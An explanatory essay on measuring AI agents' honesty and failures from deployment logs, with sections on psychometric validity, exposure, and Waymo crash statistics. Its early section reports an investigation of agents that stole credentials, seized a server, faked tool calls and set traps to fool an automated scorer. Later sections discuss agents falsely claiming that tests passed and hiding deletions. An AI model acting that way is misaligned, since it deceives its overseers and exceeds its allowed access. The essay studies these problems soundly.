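The score can be low even when the reported outcome is good, and the method can return "insufficient evidence". A first version checks twelve fields. Its scores ranged from 0.458 to 0.833 across four sets of records that looked alike. None of the records met the conditions for a replay.

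The idea is sensible, but so far Solozobov has tested it only on existing traces, with one real evaluation system and some generic file formats. He hasn't yet scored all eight properties across different evaluation systems or carried out any replays. An average can also hide the one gap that matters. A log with eleven of the twelve fields won't help the team find out whether B ran the tests if the missing field is the list of commands. A faked tool call would presumably also pass a check for whether fields are present, since its field isn't empty.

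Wijk and colleagues checked completeness more directly. They drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They found the exact action for 93 and a likely source for six more. They estimated from this that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts recorded only a little over 90% of it, because resets and cut-off files had removed some of the record.

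On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion, and these covered roughly 30% of the activity. They did not learn that agents had faked tool calls until the third visit, when they had a nearly complete set. An earlier scan for deception had missed the faked calls.

### What the agents did and why

The Hugging Face investigation tried to establish both what the agents had done and why. The records support the first inference much better.

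The investigators could check messages on the board against the agents' transcripts, since each message should match an action in one of them. An agent posted stolen credentials, another gained control of a server, and hundreds joined in. That sequence doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the agents' motives. Some of the counts are less certain, such as the figure of 700 attackers, which comes from GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators used it to read transcripts far too long for people to read in full.

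The same model tagged the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| To find task solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore opportunistically | 44 |
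| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To reset the target program | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues say they had no time to inspect these tags carefully. They also found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to accept the perspective of whichever agent it was reading about, and about 5% of the agents involved were copies of that model. Its summaries could therefore make the agents' motives look better than they were.

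The agents' actions, as well as the tags, support the main conclusion about motive, that most agents wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The agents had worked out how to compute the flags within hours of setting up the message board, so they had little need to steal answers. They wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. That belief would explain why they went on to fake tool calls and set traps to observe the scorer. Actions can be good evidence of motive when different motives would lead to different actions.

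The reasoning text gave evidence of the agents' intentions that their actions could not. In the cases the investigators read, the agents wrote about fooling the automated scorer and hardly ever about evading humans, whereas the faked calls alone might have suggested that they were hiding from people. One agent also wrote that the "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", which is strong evidence that it recognised the limit it was breaking. The scarcity of reasoning about humans is weaker evidence that the agents did not intend to deceive them, because an agent can deceive people without writing down that it means to.

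The records are even weaker evidence of why the agents had these immediate aims. Many agents took risks with their own tasks to help others and described this as altruism. But one researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, and that some may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. To separate these explanations, investigators would need to vary the training or the situation. Wijk and colleagues could not query the main model involved, and their remit did not include causes in training. The Decoder, a news site, reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

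### How a review rates the evidence on intent

Intent is also hard to establish from designed experiments. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties that could lead developers to lose control of a system. Three raters judged whether each study measured the intended property, covered its full scope and would generalise to real use. The review adapted these three criteria from the framework of Salaudeen and colleagues, and counted a study that failed any of them as only speculative evidence.

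Strategic deception had the broadest evidence, with seven assessments, and the review rates it "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. Several studies found models scheming or pretending to share their developers' aims, but Uuk and colleagues are unsure whether the models were deceiving in pursuit of a goal or pattern matching in response to artificial prompts. None of the 19 studies scored highly on how well its findings would generalise to real use.

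The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it doesn't include the Hugging Face incident. That incident would partly address the complaint about artificial settings, because the servers were real, but the agents were still working on test tasks, many of them impossible. It would do less to resolve the doubt about goals, because a transcript of an agent planning to deceive a scorer doesn't show how lasting or general that aim is.

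Uuk and colleagues recommend testing deceptive behaviour rather than relying on models' self-reports. The team can apply this to its logs, without determining B's motives, by sorting the false reports according to what B had received before writing them. Some traces will show that B received a complete test result that included failures, then claimed that everything passed. A cut-off tool result can't explain these reports, but carelessness could, so the team should describe them as reports that contradicted information B had received, and call them "bluffing" only if an experiment establishes it.

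## Do log signals group together as the theory of the construct predicts?

If the team adds B's unreported deletions, overstated fixes and false claims about tests into one honesty score, it assumes that the three tend to occur together. Messick called evidence for or against that assumption structural.

How the counts group together matters only if the team claims that they reflect one attribute of the agent. A weekly total of false statements makes sense even if the counts are unrelated.

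### What a single attribute would predict

The simplest theory is the one-factor model:

score of agent i on indicator j = loading of j × honesty of agent i + error

An indicator's loading is how strongly it responds to honesty. Suppose the team puts every indicator on a common scale (mean 0, standard deviation 1, higher meaning more honest) and the indicators' errors are unrelated to honesty and to each other. Two indicators can then correlate only because both respond to honesty, and their correlation equals the product of their loadings. If four indicators have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the first two should correlate at 0.72 and the last two at 0.42.

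The model has to reproduce the six correlations among four indicators with only four loadings, so the team can test whether it fits. The four indicators can be split into two pairs in three ways. For each split, the team multiplies the correlation within one pair by the correlation within the other. Under the model the three products should be equal, and here they are all about 0.30 (0.72 × 0.42, 0.63 × 0.48 and 0.54 × 0.56). If the products from real data differ by more than sampling error, a single attribute can't explain the correlations. Three indicators are too few for this test, because three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations.

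An indicator that hardly correlates with the others also counts against the model, as do honesty indicators that correlate as strongly with something else, such as politeness, as with each other. *AI Measurement Science*, a textbook by Truong and Koyejo (2025), describes checking this by measuring each attribute with at least two methods. For example, an LLM judge could rate both honesty and politeness, while a program checks honesty against the tool calls. If the judge's honesty ratings correlate better with its own politeness ratings than with the program's results, they probably reflect the judge's general impression of the transcript.

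Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how consistently the items in a scale vary together, cannot replace these tests. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites a study that gave a human personality questionnaire to three language models. Alpha was acceptable, but the answers did not fit the five personality factors found in people. The models also tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite.

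### What factor studies of benchmarks have found

Factor models are much easier to test on benchmark scores, because researchers have many more systems to compare. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, such as detecting sarcasm and parsing logical formulas. Every pair of tasks correlated positively, at 0.64 on average, and a single factor explained 72% of the variance the tasks shared.

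The factor may partly reflect model size, which we can measure without a test, rather than one general ability. Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, and when Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted, the average correlation between scores fell to 0.48.

Kearns proposes a model in which size influences several capabilities. He also rescales the scores to allow for guessing and for the ceiling at 100%. The dominant factor disappears, and the three largest factors explain 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. He credits this to treating size separately. But he found nearly the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%) in the rescaled data when he left size out, so the rescaling probably explains most of the change. The number of attributes researchers find can thus depend on the scale they use. This would matter for misbehaviour in logs, where many rates are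 close to zero.

Freiesleben's proposal to start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities has also had an early test. Kearns describes a 2024 study in which Ilić and Gignac sorted benchmark tasks by the human abilities they seemed to require, then tried to fit the theory to results from 591 AI models. They couldn't get an acceptable fit. A statistical model with one general factor and one factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge fit better.

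Even a dominant factor can be interpreted in more than one way. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. The paper treats this both as strong evidence of a general capability and as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. The team cannot tell from either study whether different kinds of false report occur together.

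### Why deployment logs rarely permit the test

These studies start from what Truong and Koyejo call a response matrix, a table with a row for each system and a column for each item. One of their examples is SWE-bench, with 134 agents and 500 tasks. Researchers can correlate two columns because the same agents attempted both tasks.

Suppose the team has 10,000 sessions from A and 10,000 from B. Its table has two rows, one per agent, and 20,000 columns, one per task. Each column contains only one result, because every session is a different task and only one agent attempted it. The team therefore can't calculate any correlations between tasks across agents.

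The team could instead give each agent one overall rate for each indicator. The columns would then be the same for all agents, although the rates would still come from different work and different users. But each agent would supply only one row, so there could be too few rows to estimate correlations precisely. Suppose the team finds logs from nine agents, and the rates of false test claims and unreported deletions correlate at 0.60. The usual way to calculate a confidence interval is to convert the correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which is 0.693 here. The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), or 0.408 for nine agents. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a 95% interval from about −0.11 to 0.90, so the two kinds of false report could be unrelated or almost the same thing.

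Parikh's 14 configurations had the advantage of identical tasks, but a correlation of 0.60 across 14 configurations would still have a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.86. Narrowing that interval to between 0.50 and 0.68 would take about 190 agents. Benchmark studies can have the same problem. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.82 between benchmarks, but it allowed pairs of benchmarks with only five models in common. With five models, a correlation of 0.82 has an interval from about −0.23 to 0.99.

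Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they assume that the systems are independent draws from some population, and nine versions of one agent are closely related. Kearns also doubts that language models form a stable population, partly because companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests.

Correlating the indicators across B's 10,000 sessions wouldn't test the one-factor model, because in that model B's honesty is the same in every session. Any correlation must come from something else, usually differences in tasks and users.

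Suppose half of B's sessions involve difficult projects. In those sessions, B makes a false test claim 20% of the time and hides a deletion 20% of the time, independently. It does neither in easy projects. The two behaviours then correlate at 0.11 across all sessions, purely because both occur in difficult projects. The correlation across agents could even be negative, for example if agents that write long reports make more false claims about tests but leave fewer deletions unmentioned.

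Differences between tasks can be far larger than differences between systems. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) tested two models on tau2-bench, a newer version of the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. Im counted "premature commitments", in which the agent changes the database when the task calls for no change. Without added safeguards, the two models did this in 18.0% and 20.7% of airline conversations, but each did it in only 0.8% of retail conversations. Im suggests that the airline tasks contain more requests that an agent has to refuse. If the team pooled airline and retail conversations, any two faults that are common in airline work would look related.

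### Is "success" one attribute?

Teams often reduce a whole session to one verdict, success or failure. Im's main question was whether different ways of reaching that verdict are interchangeable. The study ran 90 tasks with two models, four levels of safeguards and three repetitions, which makes 2,160 conversations. Im scored each one in four ways:

- The benchmark's own score compares the final state of the database and the required actions with the answer key.
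- An LLM judge, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the transcript, as it might in a deployed service.
- The same judge reads the transcript along with the company's policy.
- A simple rule checks whether the task called for a change to the database and whether one took place.

When the judge scored the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's score on only 56.2% of conversations. That is only slightly above the roughly 53% agreement expected by chance, given that the judge passed about 96% of conversations and the benchmark passed 53%. Cohen's kappa works out at about 0.07.

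Two people then labelled 120 conversations on three separate questions: whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it complied with policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. The table shows how often each method matched their final labels, weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations.

| Method | Task | Policy | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own score | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
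| Judge | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% |
| Judge with policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% |
| Simple rule | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% |
| Answering "yes" every time | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% |

No method beat always answering "yes" on policy. The labels may be partly the reason, because the two people who labelled the data, Im and a colleague, agreed on policy at a kappa of only 0.306, even after a meeting to clarify the criterion.

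The judge also passed all 11 labelled conversations in which the agent had made a premature commitment. The simple rule caught all 11, partly because of how Im defined the group. Im put a conversation in it only if the people rejected the agent's decision and the change was unexpected, which is what the rule checks.

Im concludes that the methods measure different properties. The study establishes that they aren't interchangeable, since a company could report a success rate of 96% or 53% for the same conversations, depending on the method. But disagreement alone doesn't show that two methods measure different things, because one of them may just be bad. The judge seems to have measured none of the three properties well, since it was barely better than always answering "yes" on the task and on commitment, and slightly worse on policy.

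The human labels are better evidence against a single success score. Of the 120 conversations, 83 complied with policy, but only 55 of those were also right on the other two questions. An agent might, for example, confirm a request properly and then apply it to the wrong item. Im chose the sample partly by how the methods disagreed, so these counts aren't rates for all conversations. Two agents could have the same success rate even though one mostly breaks rules and the other mostly makes mistakes while following them. The team would need to report the three results separately to see this difference.

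### When the signal changes but the agent doesn't

Suppose B's rate of false test claims falls from 4% of sessions to 2% after an update. Before the team concludes that B has become more honest, it has to establish that the rate still means the same thing. Testing specialists call this measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives a formal definition from Meredith:

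F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the score, ξ is the attribute, g is the group and F is the distribution of scores. Two equally honest agents should have the same chance of any given score, whichever version, interface or group of users their sessions come from.

An interface change can easily break this condition. Suppose that in 40% of sessions B used to say whether the tests passed, and one in ten of those statements was false, which gives the original 4%. The update adds a panel that displays test results next to the chat, so users stop asking about them and B mentions tests in only 20% of sessions. One statement in ten is still false, so the rate falls to 2% even though B is just as truthful about tests as before.

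A weaker condition, metric invariance, requires only that the loadings stay the same. The panel breaks this too, because if agents make half as many statements about tests, the same difference in honesty produces half the difference in the rate. Even with equal loadings, the team couldn't compare the rates, because an interface might raise or lower every agent's rate by a fixed amount.

The signal also depends on the judge. Im gave the labelled conversations to a stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, with and without the policy in its prompt. Of the 55 conversations that people had marked right on all three questions, the judge failed 11 without the policy and 40 with it, so a dashboard would have shown a sharp drop in quality when only the judge's prompt had changed.

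Replacing the judge model can have a similar effect. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven language models score earnings-call transcripts on 13 measures, such as uncertainty and the clarity of management's answers. The models' rankings correlated at only 0.52 on average. Averaging scores from several models made the rankings more stable for most measures, but the level of the scores still depended on which models were included.

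The same instrument can also work differently on different groups. In one of Im's safeguards, a model checked the evidence before each change to the database, but it received only the first 800 characters of each message. In retail, 59.4% of tool results were longer than that, compared with 27.5% in airline work. In one retail conversation, this limit cut off an order's status, and the safeguard rejected a valid request five times. Im didn't measure how often this happened. If the team's judge reads shortened transcripts, it could make more mistakes about users whose projects produce long test results.

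The team can test for some of these problems. When it changes the judge, it can have the old and new judges score the same stored sessions. When it changes the interface, it can keep the agent's version fixed and randomly assign users to the old or new interface for a while. If the rate of false claims falls only for users with the panel, the panel caused the fall. But the team has to run this comparison before it retires the old interface, because the stored sessions can't show what B would have written with the panel.

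## Which users and how many opportunities do the counts represent?

Suppose last month's logs contain 40 false claims about tests from agent A and 90 from agent B. B may be less honest than A, or it may simply have had more sessions, or users who asked about tests more often. The team can't tell which without knowing each agent's exposure, meaning the number and kind of opportunities it had to make a false claim. Makers of driverless cars have dealt with this problem since 2014, when California began to require crash reports from companies testing them. Few other deployed AI systems have such a long public record.

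### Three public records of automated driving

California also requires these companies to report disengagements, when a safety driver takes control because of a technical failure or some other concern. *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, gives a total of more than 9 million test miles for the year to November 2025. Disengagements per mile are not a sound basis for ranking the companies, because a low rate can come from good software, or from quiet roads and drivers who hesitate to intervene.

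Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that disengagement reports alone can't establish whose cars are safer, because companies choose their own routes, vehicles and testing strategies. The reports also leave out simulation, private roads and some testing outside California. In *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the department announced new reporting rules that focus on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, and require data on miles travelled. Some of the rules take effect later than others, so comparisons between years will need care.

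The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has collected crash reports under a Standing General Order since 2021. Under the current rules, set out in NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a company must report a crash if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. For a fully automated system, the company must report within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. It must report less serious crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if its own vehicle hit something or was the only one involved. There was no damage threshold before June 2025, so a fall in reports after that date wouldn't by itself show that the cars had become safer.

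Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company may report more crashes because its vehicles covered more miles, or because they transmit more data and so alert it to more of its crashes. NHTSA has declined to add mileage to the order, which it calls an "early-warning mechanism" and not a basis for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. This is reasonable for a regulator looking for defects, since one well-described crash can reveal a faulty braking system whatever the mileage. But nobody can calculate a crash rate without knowing the mileage.

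Mileage-adjusted studies divide crashes by miles driven and compare the result with a rate for human drivers. Lin and colleagues consider these studies stronger evidence for comparisons, but only within the conditions the researchers matched. A result from dry city streets doesn't establish how the cars would do on snowy mountain roads.

### Waymo and human drivers

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its mileage voluntarily. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison published in 2024 covered about 7.1 million miles and found that the rate of injury crashes was 80% below the human rate and the rate of police-reported crashes was 55% below.

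Waymo's latest data run to June 2026 and cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Outcome | Waymo vehicles per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Crash with an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
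| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The human benchmark comes from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Location greatly affects the benchmark, which for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. The five city benchmarks average 3.77 when weighted by Waymo's miles in each city, and this is the figure in the table. The table therefore compares Waymo's cars with human drivers across the same mix of cities.

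Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. This correction is uncertain because reporting habits may differ between cities. But without it, the human rate would still be about 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68), and Waymo's rate would be about 74% lower than that.

A less obvious mistake is to compare rates that count different units. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving about 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Waymo's figures are for its own crashed vehicles, so comparing them with 1.9 instead of 3.3 would make Waymo's relative crash rate look more than 70% higher than it should. The team could make the same mistake by dividing A's false claims by sessions and B's by closing messages.

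Waymo can't adjust for some differences between its driving and human driving because nobody has the necessary mileage data. For example, crash rates are higher late at night, but the human mileage figures are annual averages that aren't broken down by time of day. The comparison is therefore biased against Waymo if its cars drive a larger share of their miles late at night than human drivers do, and in its favour if they drive a smaller share.

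The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made an independent comparison using older data. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) began with 1,692 federal reports on automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then excluded incidents that weren't crashes, weren't on public roads or didn't involve active automation, along with two that lacked a usable description, which left 736. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered yes or possibly for only 22%.

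Carrier Management (2026) reports that driverless Waymo cars were involved in 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The judgements about police reporting are subjective, but a few disputed cases couldn't account for the difference, because at the human rate there would have been about 203 such crashes.

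The results for individual cities are less uniform. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* gives crash rates 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own analysis found 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies cover different years and count different crashes. Teoh and colleagues also compared Waymo with drivers across each whole urban area, while Waymo adjusted for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive, which may explain part of the difference.

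Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, points out that the "average" driver includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted, so the result doesn't show that Waymo crashes less often than an attentive one. He adds that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. This suggests that Waymo's cars spend more time on slow streets, but it doesn't prove it, because the figures are shares of crashes, not of miles driven.

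Even so, two groups of researchers using different methods have found large reductions, and the evidence is strong that Waymo's cars crash less per mile than the average human driver on the streets they use. The evidence that they drive safely in general is much weaker. Stillman, in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*, reports that Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway trips after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars have also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, and crash counts leave out these failures unless they lead to a collision.

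### Five mismatches and an evaluation contract

Lin and colleagues sort such problems into kinds of mismatch between the data and the claim. They propose that evaluators write an "evaluation contract", a statement of what must be true for the data to support the claim. The table applies their scheme to the two coding agents, which Lin and colleagues don't discuss.

| Mismatch | In automated driving | For agents A and B | What the contract must state |
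|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | Crash counts miss a car that ignores a school bus | Counts of false test claims miss hidden deletions | The capability in question, and why the measured outcome represents it |
| Exposure | Crash totals come without mileage | Totals of false claims come without the number of sessions that involved tests | The opportunities over which the evaluator measures performance |
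| Domain | Someone applies results from city streets to freeways | Someone applies results from small websites to banking software | The conditions and users that the claim covers |
| Capture | Cars that transmit more data generate more crash reports | A's software logs every command, while B's logs only some | How people or software record, classify and release events |
| Governance | Waymo supplies the mileage for its own comparison | The company that sells B chooses what to compare it with | Who has the data, who built the comparison and how independent they are |

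Evaluators are supposed to begin with the claim and then ask what evidence it needs. This resembles Kane's method of writing out the steps from observation to decision. Lin and colleagues usefully treat exposure and domain as parts of the claim rather than as corrections to make afterwards. For example, the claim "B misreports less often" is incomplete without "per session in which the user asked for tests, among professional developers".

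They also want developers to plan the evaluation before deployment, because some information can't be recovered later. If the software never recorded whether a user asked for tests, the team has to guess from the conversation.

Lin and colleagues haven't tried the contract on a real evaluation, and they say further research must establish how well it transfers beyond driving. The contract also has no rule for deciding when a mismatch is too large. A contract for Waymo's study would disclose that nobody adjusted for time of day, but a reader would still have to work out whether this could plausibly account for all of an 82% difference. Disclosure is most useful when it comes with a calculation like the correction for unreported crashes.

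### When the better agent has the worse rate

Correct counts with correct denominators can still rank two agents in the wrong order. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the team sorts sessions into easy and hard ones and counts the sessions in which each agent fails.

| | Easy sessions | Hard sessions | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 9 of 900 (1.0%) | 10 of 100 (10.0%) | 19 of 1,000 (1.9%) |
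| Agent B | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 64 of 800 (8.0%) | 65 of 1,000 (6.5%) |

B has the lower failure rate in both groups, yet its overall rate is more than three times A's. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens because 80% of B's sessions are hard, compared with 10% of A's. Perhaps the company sells B as its premium agent, and users save their hardest problems for it.

The remedy is to calculate what each agent's rate would be on the same mix of work. The two agents together had 1,100 easy sessions and 900 hard ones, or 55% and 45%. With those weights, the rates become:

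A: 0.55 × 1.0% + 0.45 × 10.0% = 5.05%

B: 0.55 × 0.5% + 0.45 × 8.0% = 3.875%

The rates change with the mix of easy and hard work. On A's mix, they are 1.9% for A and 1.25% for B, and on B's mix they are 8.2% and 6.5%. B has the lower rate on each mix because it did better in both groups. If A had been better at easy work and B at hard work, the choice of mix could have determined which had the lower rate. In that case, the team should report the groups separately or use the mix of work it expects after release.

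Reweighting also makes the answer less certain than 2,000 sessions might suggest, because about 89% of A's reweighted rate (4.5 of the 5.05 percentage points) comes from hard sessions, and A had only 100 of them. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.7 percentage points in A's favour to 4.0 in B's. Because this interval includes zero, the team can say that the original ranking was misleading, but not that B is better.

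The team should judge a task's difficulty from what was known before the agent began, such as the request and the size of the project. If it counts a session as hard because it was long or full of errors, an agent that creates its own difficulties will appear to have been given harder tasks. Adjusting for difficulty would then discount the failures that the team wants to measure.

Even a sensible difficulty label leaves out differences that can affect failure rates. Suppose "hard" covers two kinds of session that the log doesn't distinguish, and both agents fail in 5% of moderately hard sessions and 15% of very hard ones. If A's hard sessions are split evenly between the two kinds, A fails in 10% of them. If 70% of B's are only moderately hard, B fails in 8%. These are the rates in the table, even though the agents perform equally well on each kind of session. Unrecorded differences in programming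 language, the user's experience or how clearly people write their requests could have the same effect.

Reweighting can't compare two agents on a kind of work that one of them never did. Waymo says its data include no appreciable snow, so reweighting the data can't show how its cars handle snow. Randomly assigning users to A or B would balance both recorded and unrecorded differences between the two groups, apart from chance variation. Where the company can't randomize, the team could give both agents the same set of designed tasks.

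### What the absence of failures can rule out

Evaluators care most about harms that are rare, and a log may contain none of them. If a harm has probability p at each of n independent opportunities, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing none solves this equation:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 opportunities without a case, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 0.3%. An evaluator would need about 100,000 conversations without a case to rule out a rate of 3 in 100,000, the threshold that Williams and colleagues chose for new kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT.

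Waymo lists a 100% reduction in crashes with a serious injury or death in Atlanta because its cars had none there. But they had driven only 8.6 million miles in the city, so the upper bound on their crash rate is about 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human benchmark of 0.22. A fleet that crashed at the human rate would have about a 15% chance of having no such crash over that distance, so the Atlanta data alone can't establish that Waymo is safer on this measure. Waymo's cars also had no such crashes in Los Angeles, but they drove 67.1 million miles there, so the upper bound is about 0.045, well below the benchmark of 0.15.

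The hard part of applying the rule to a deployment log is deciding what n is. Suppose B has never deleted a live database in 10,000 sessions, but had access to one in only 300 of them. B had only 300 opportunities to delete one, so the bound is 1% per opportunity. Counting all 10,000 sessions gives a bound of 0.03% per session, but a company that then gives every user's agent access to a live database can't rely on that lower figure.

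The rule also assumes that the evaluator would have noticed every case. If a judge catches only one case in five, as happened with the customer-service agents in *Catching One in Five*, the bound becomes about 15/n.

Repeated sessions from the same user break the assumption of independence. Suppose the 10,000 sessions came from 50 developers with 200 sessions each, and that B deletes a live database only for people who have given it an administrator's password. A developer who hasn't given B the password by the first session may never do so, and the next 199 sessions then add almost no information about the danger. If 3% of all developers have given B such a password, a random group of 50 has about a 22% chance of including none of them. In the worst case, n is the number of developers, 50, and the team can say only that the problem probably affects fewer than 6% of developers.

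Most cases fall between 50 and 10,000 opportunities. A common rough correction divides the number of sessions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of sessions per user and ρ is the correlation between sessions from the same user. With m = 200 and ρ = 0.05, the 10,000 sessions count as about 913 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.03% to about 0.33%. The team can't estimate ρ from a log with no cases of the event. They would have to use a value from a related event that does occur, such as deleting the wrong file, and report how the bound changes if that value is wrong.

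The same problem extends beyond individual users. Developers at one company may share settings and templates, and all of B's users receive the same software update. A million sessions recorded before an update may provide little evidence about the first session after it.

### Who is missing from the logs

All these calculations concern the sessions that reached the log. The people and harms that didn't reach it probably differ from those that did.

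Logs can leave out some users, such as those who opt out of data collection. The developers in SWE-chat had all agreed to publish their sessions, so someone fixing a hospital's private records system would be unlikely to appear there. Business customers often buy AI services under contracts that limit what the provider may store or read. A provider could therefore have excellent data on students and hobbyists but very little on banks, even if banks use the agent for its riskiest work.

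A simple calculation gives the possible size of the error. Suppose the log covers 70% of B's sessions, and B fails in 2% of those. If x is the failure rate in the other 30%, then:

overall rate = 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × x

The overall rate could be anything from 1.4%, if B never fails in the missing sessions, to 31.4%, if it always does. Both extremes are implausible, but narrowing the range requires evidence from outside the log. If the team has reason to think that B fails at most three times as often in the missing sessions as in the logged ones, it can put the overall rate at no more than 3.2%. Collecting ten times as many sessions from the same users would not narrow the range.

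An agent can look as if it is improving when the users it fails most often leave. Suppose B has 1,000 users with the same number of sessions each. It fails in 20% of sessions for the 200 users with unusual projects and in 2% for the other 800, so the overall failure rate is 5.6%. If half of the first group leave and everyone else stays, next month's rate is 4.0%, although B hasn't changed. The team can detect this by following everyone who started in the same month and checking who stopped, but this won't show what would have happened to those users if they had stayed.

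Sessions from heavy users can also hide a problem that affects most people. Suppose 10 experts have 500 sessions each and 500 beginners have 10 each, and B fails in 1% of the experts' sessions and 5% of the beginners'. The failure rate per session is 3%, because each group supplies half the sessions, but the average rate per user is about 4.9%, because nearly all users are beginners. The per-session rate helps estimate how many failures the support staff will see, and the per-user rate helps describe what B is like for the people who try it.

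Some harms never appear in the conversation. A coding agent may introduce a security flaw that someone exploits six months later. A person may follow a chatbot's bad medical advice and never report what happened. Someone who has never used the chatbot may lose money to a scam it helped write. In each case, the log may show a short, polite exchange in which the user thanks the system.

Car manufacturers also don't hear about every incident. NHTSA notes that if a privately owned car with driver assistance crashes, the manufacturer may not find out unless the owner gets in touch. The regulator therefore checks company reports against other sources, including police reports, news coverage and consumer complaints. In the same way, the team could look for B's code in later bug reports and security fixes. It could also ask business customers to run the agreed count on their own systems and send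 back only the totals. The team would still miss any harm that nobody had traced to the agent.

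## Do users' reactions show whether the system served them well?

The developer in the invoicing example gave a thumbs-up to a false report, then complained the next morning. A team that counted only ratings would conclude that the agent had served him well.

Ratings and complaints are explicit feedback, because the user means to give an opinion. Retries, edits and accepted suggestions are implicit feedback, because someone else later infers an opinion from what the user did while working. Both kinds need what Messick called external evidence before a team can treat them as measures of good service. Convergent evidence shows that the signal agrees with other measures of good service, and discriminant evidence shows that it agrees less well with measures of other things. If B's thumbs-up rate measures good service, code from sessions with a thumbs-up should need fewer repairs later, and the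 rate shouldn't depend much on how cheerful B sounds.

### Clicks and position in web search

Clicks on search results reflect the results' positions as well as people's preferences. People mostly click on what they have looked at, and they look at the top of the list first. They also trust the search engine, so they are more likely to think a result is relevant if it is near the top, whether or not it is. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) recounts that Joachims and colleagues concluded in 2005 that this trust affects what people click.

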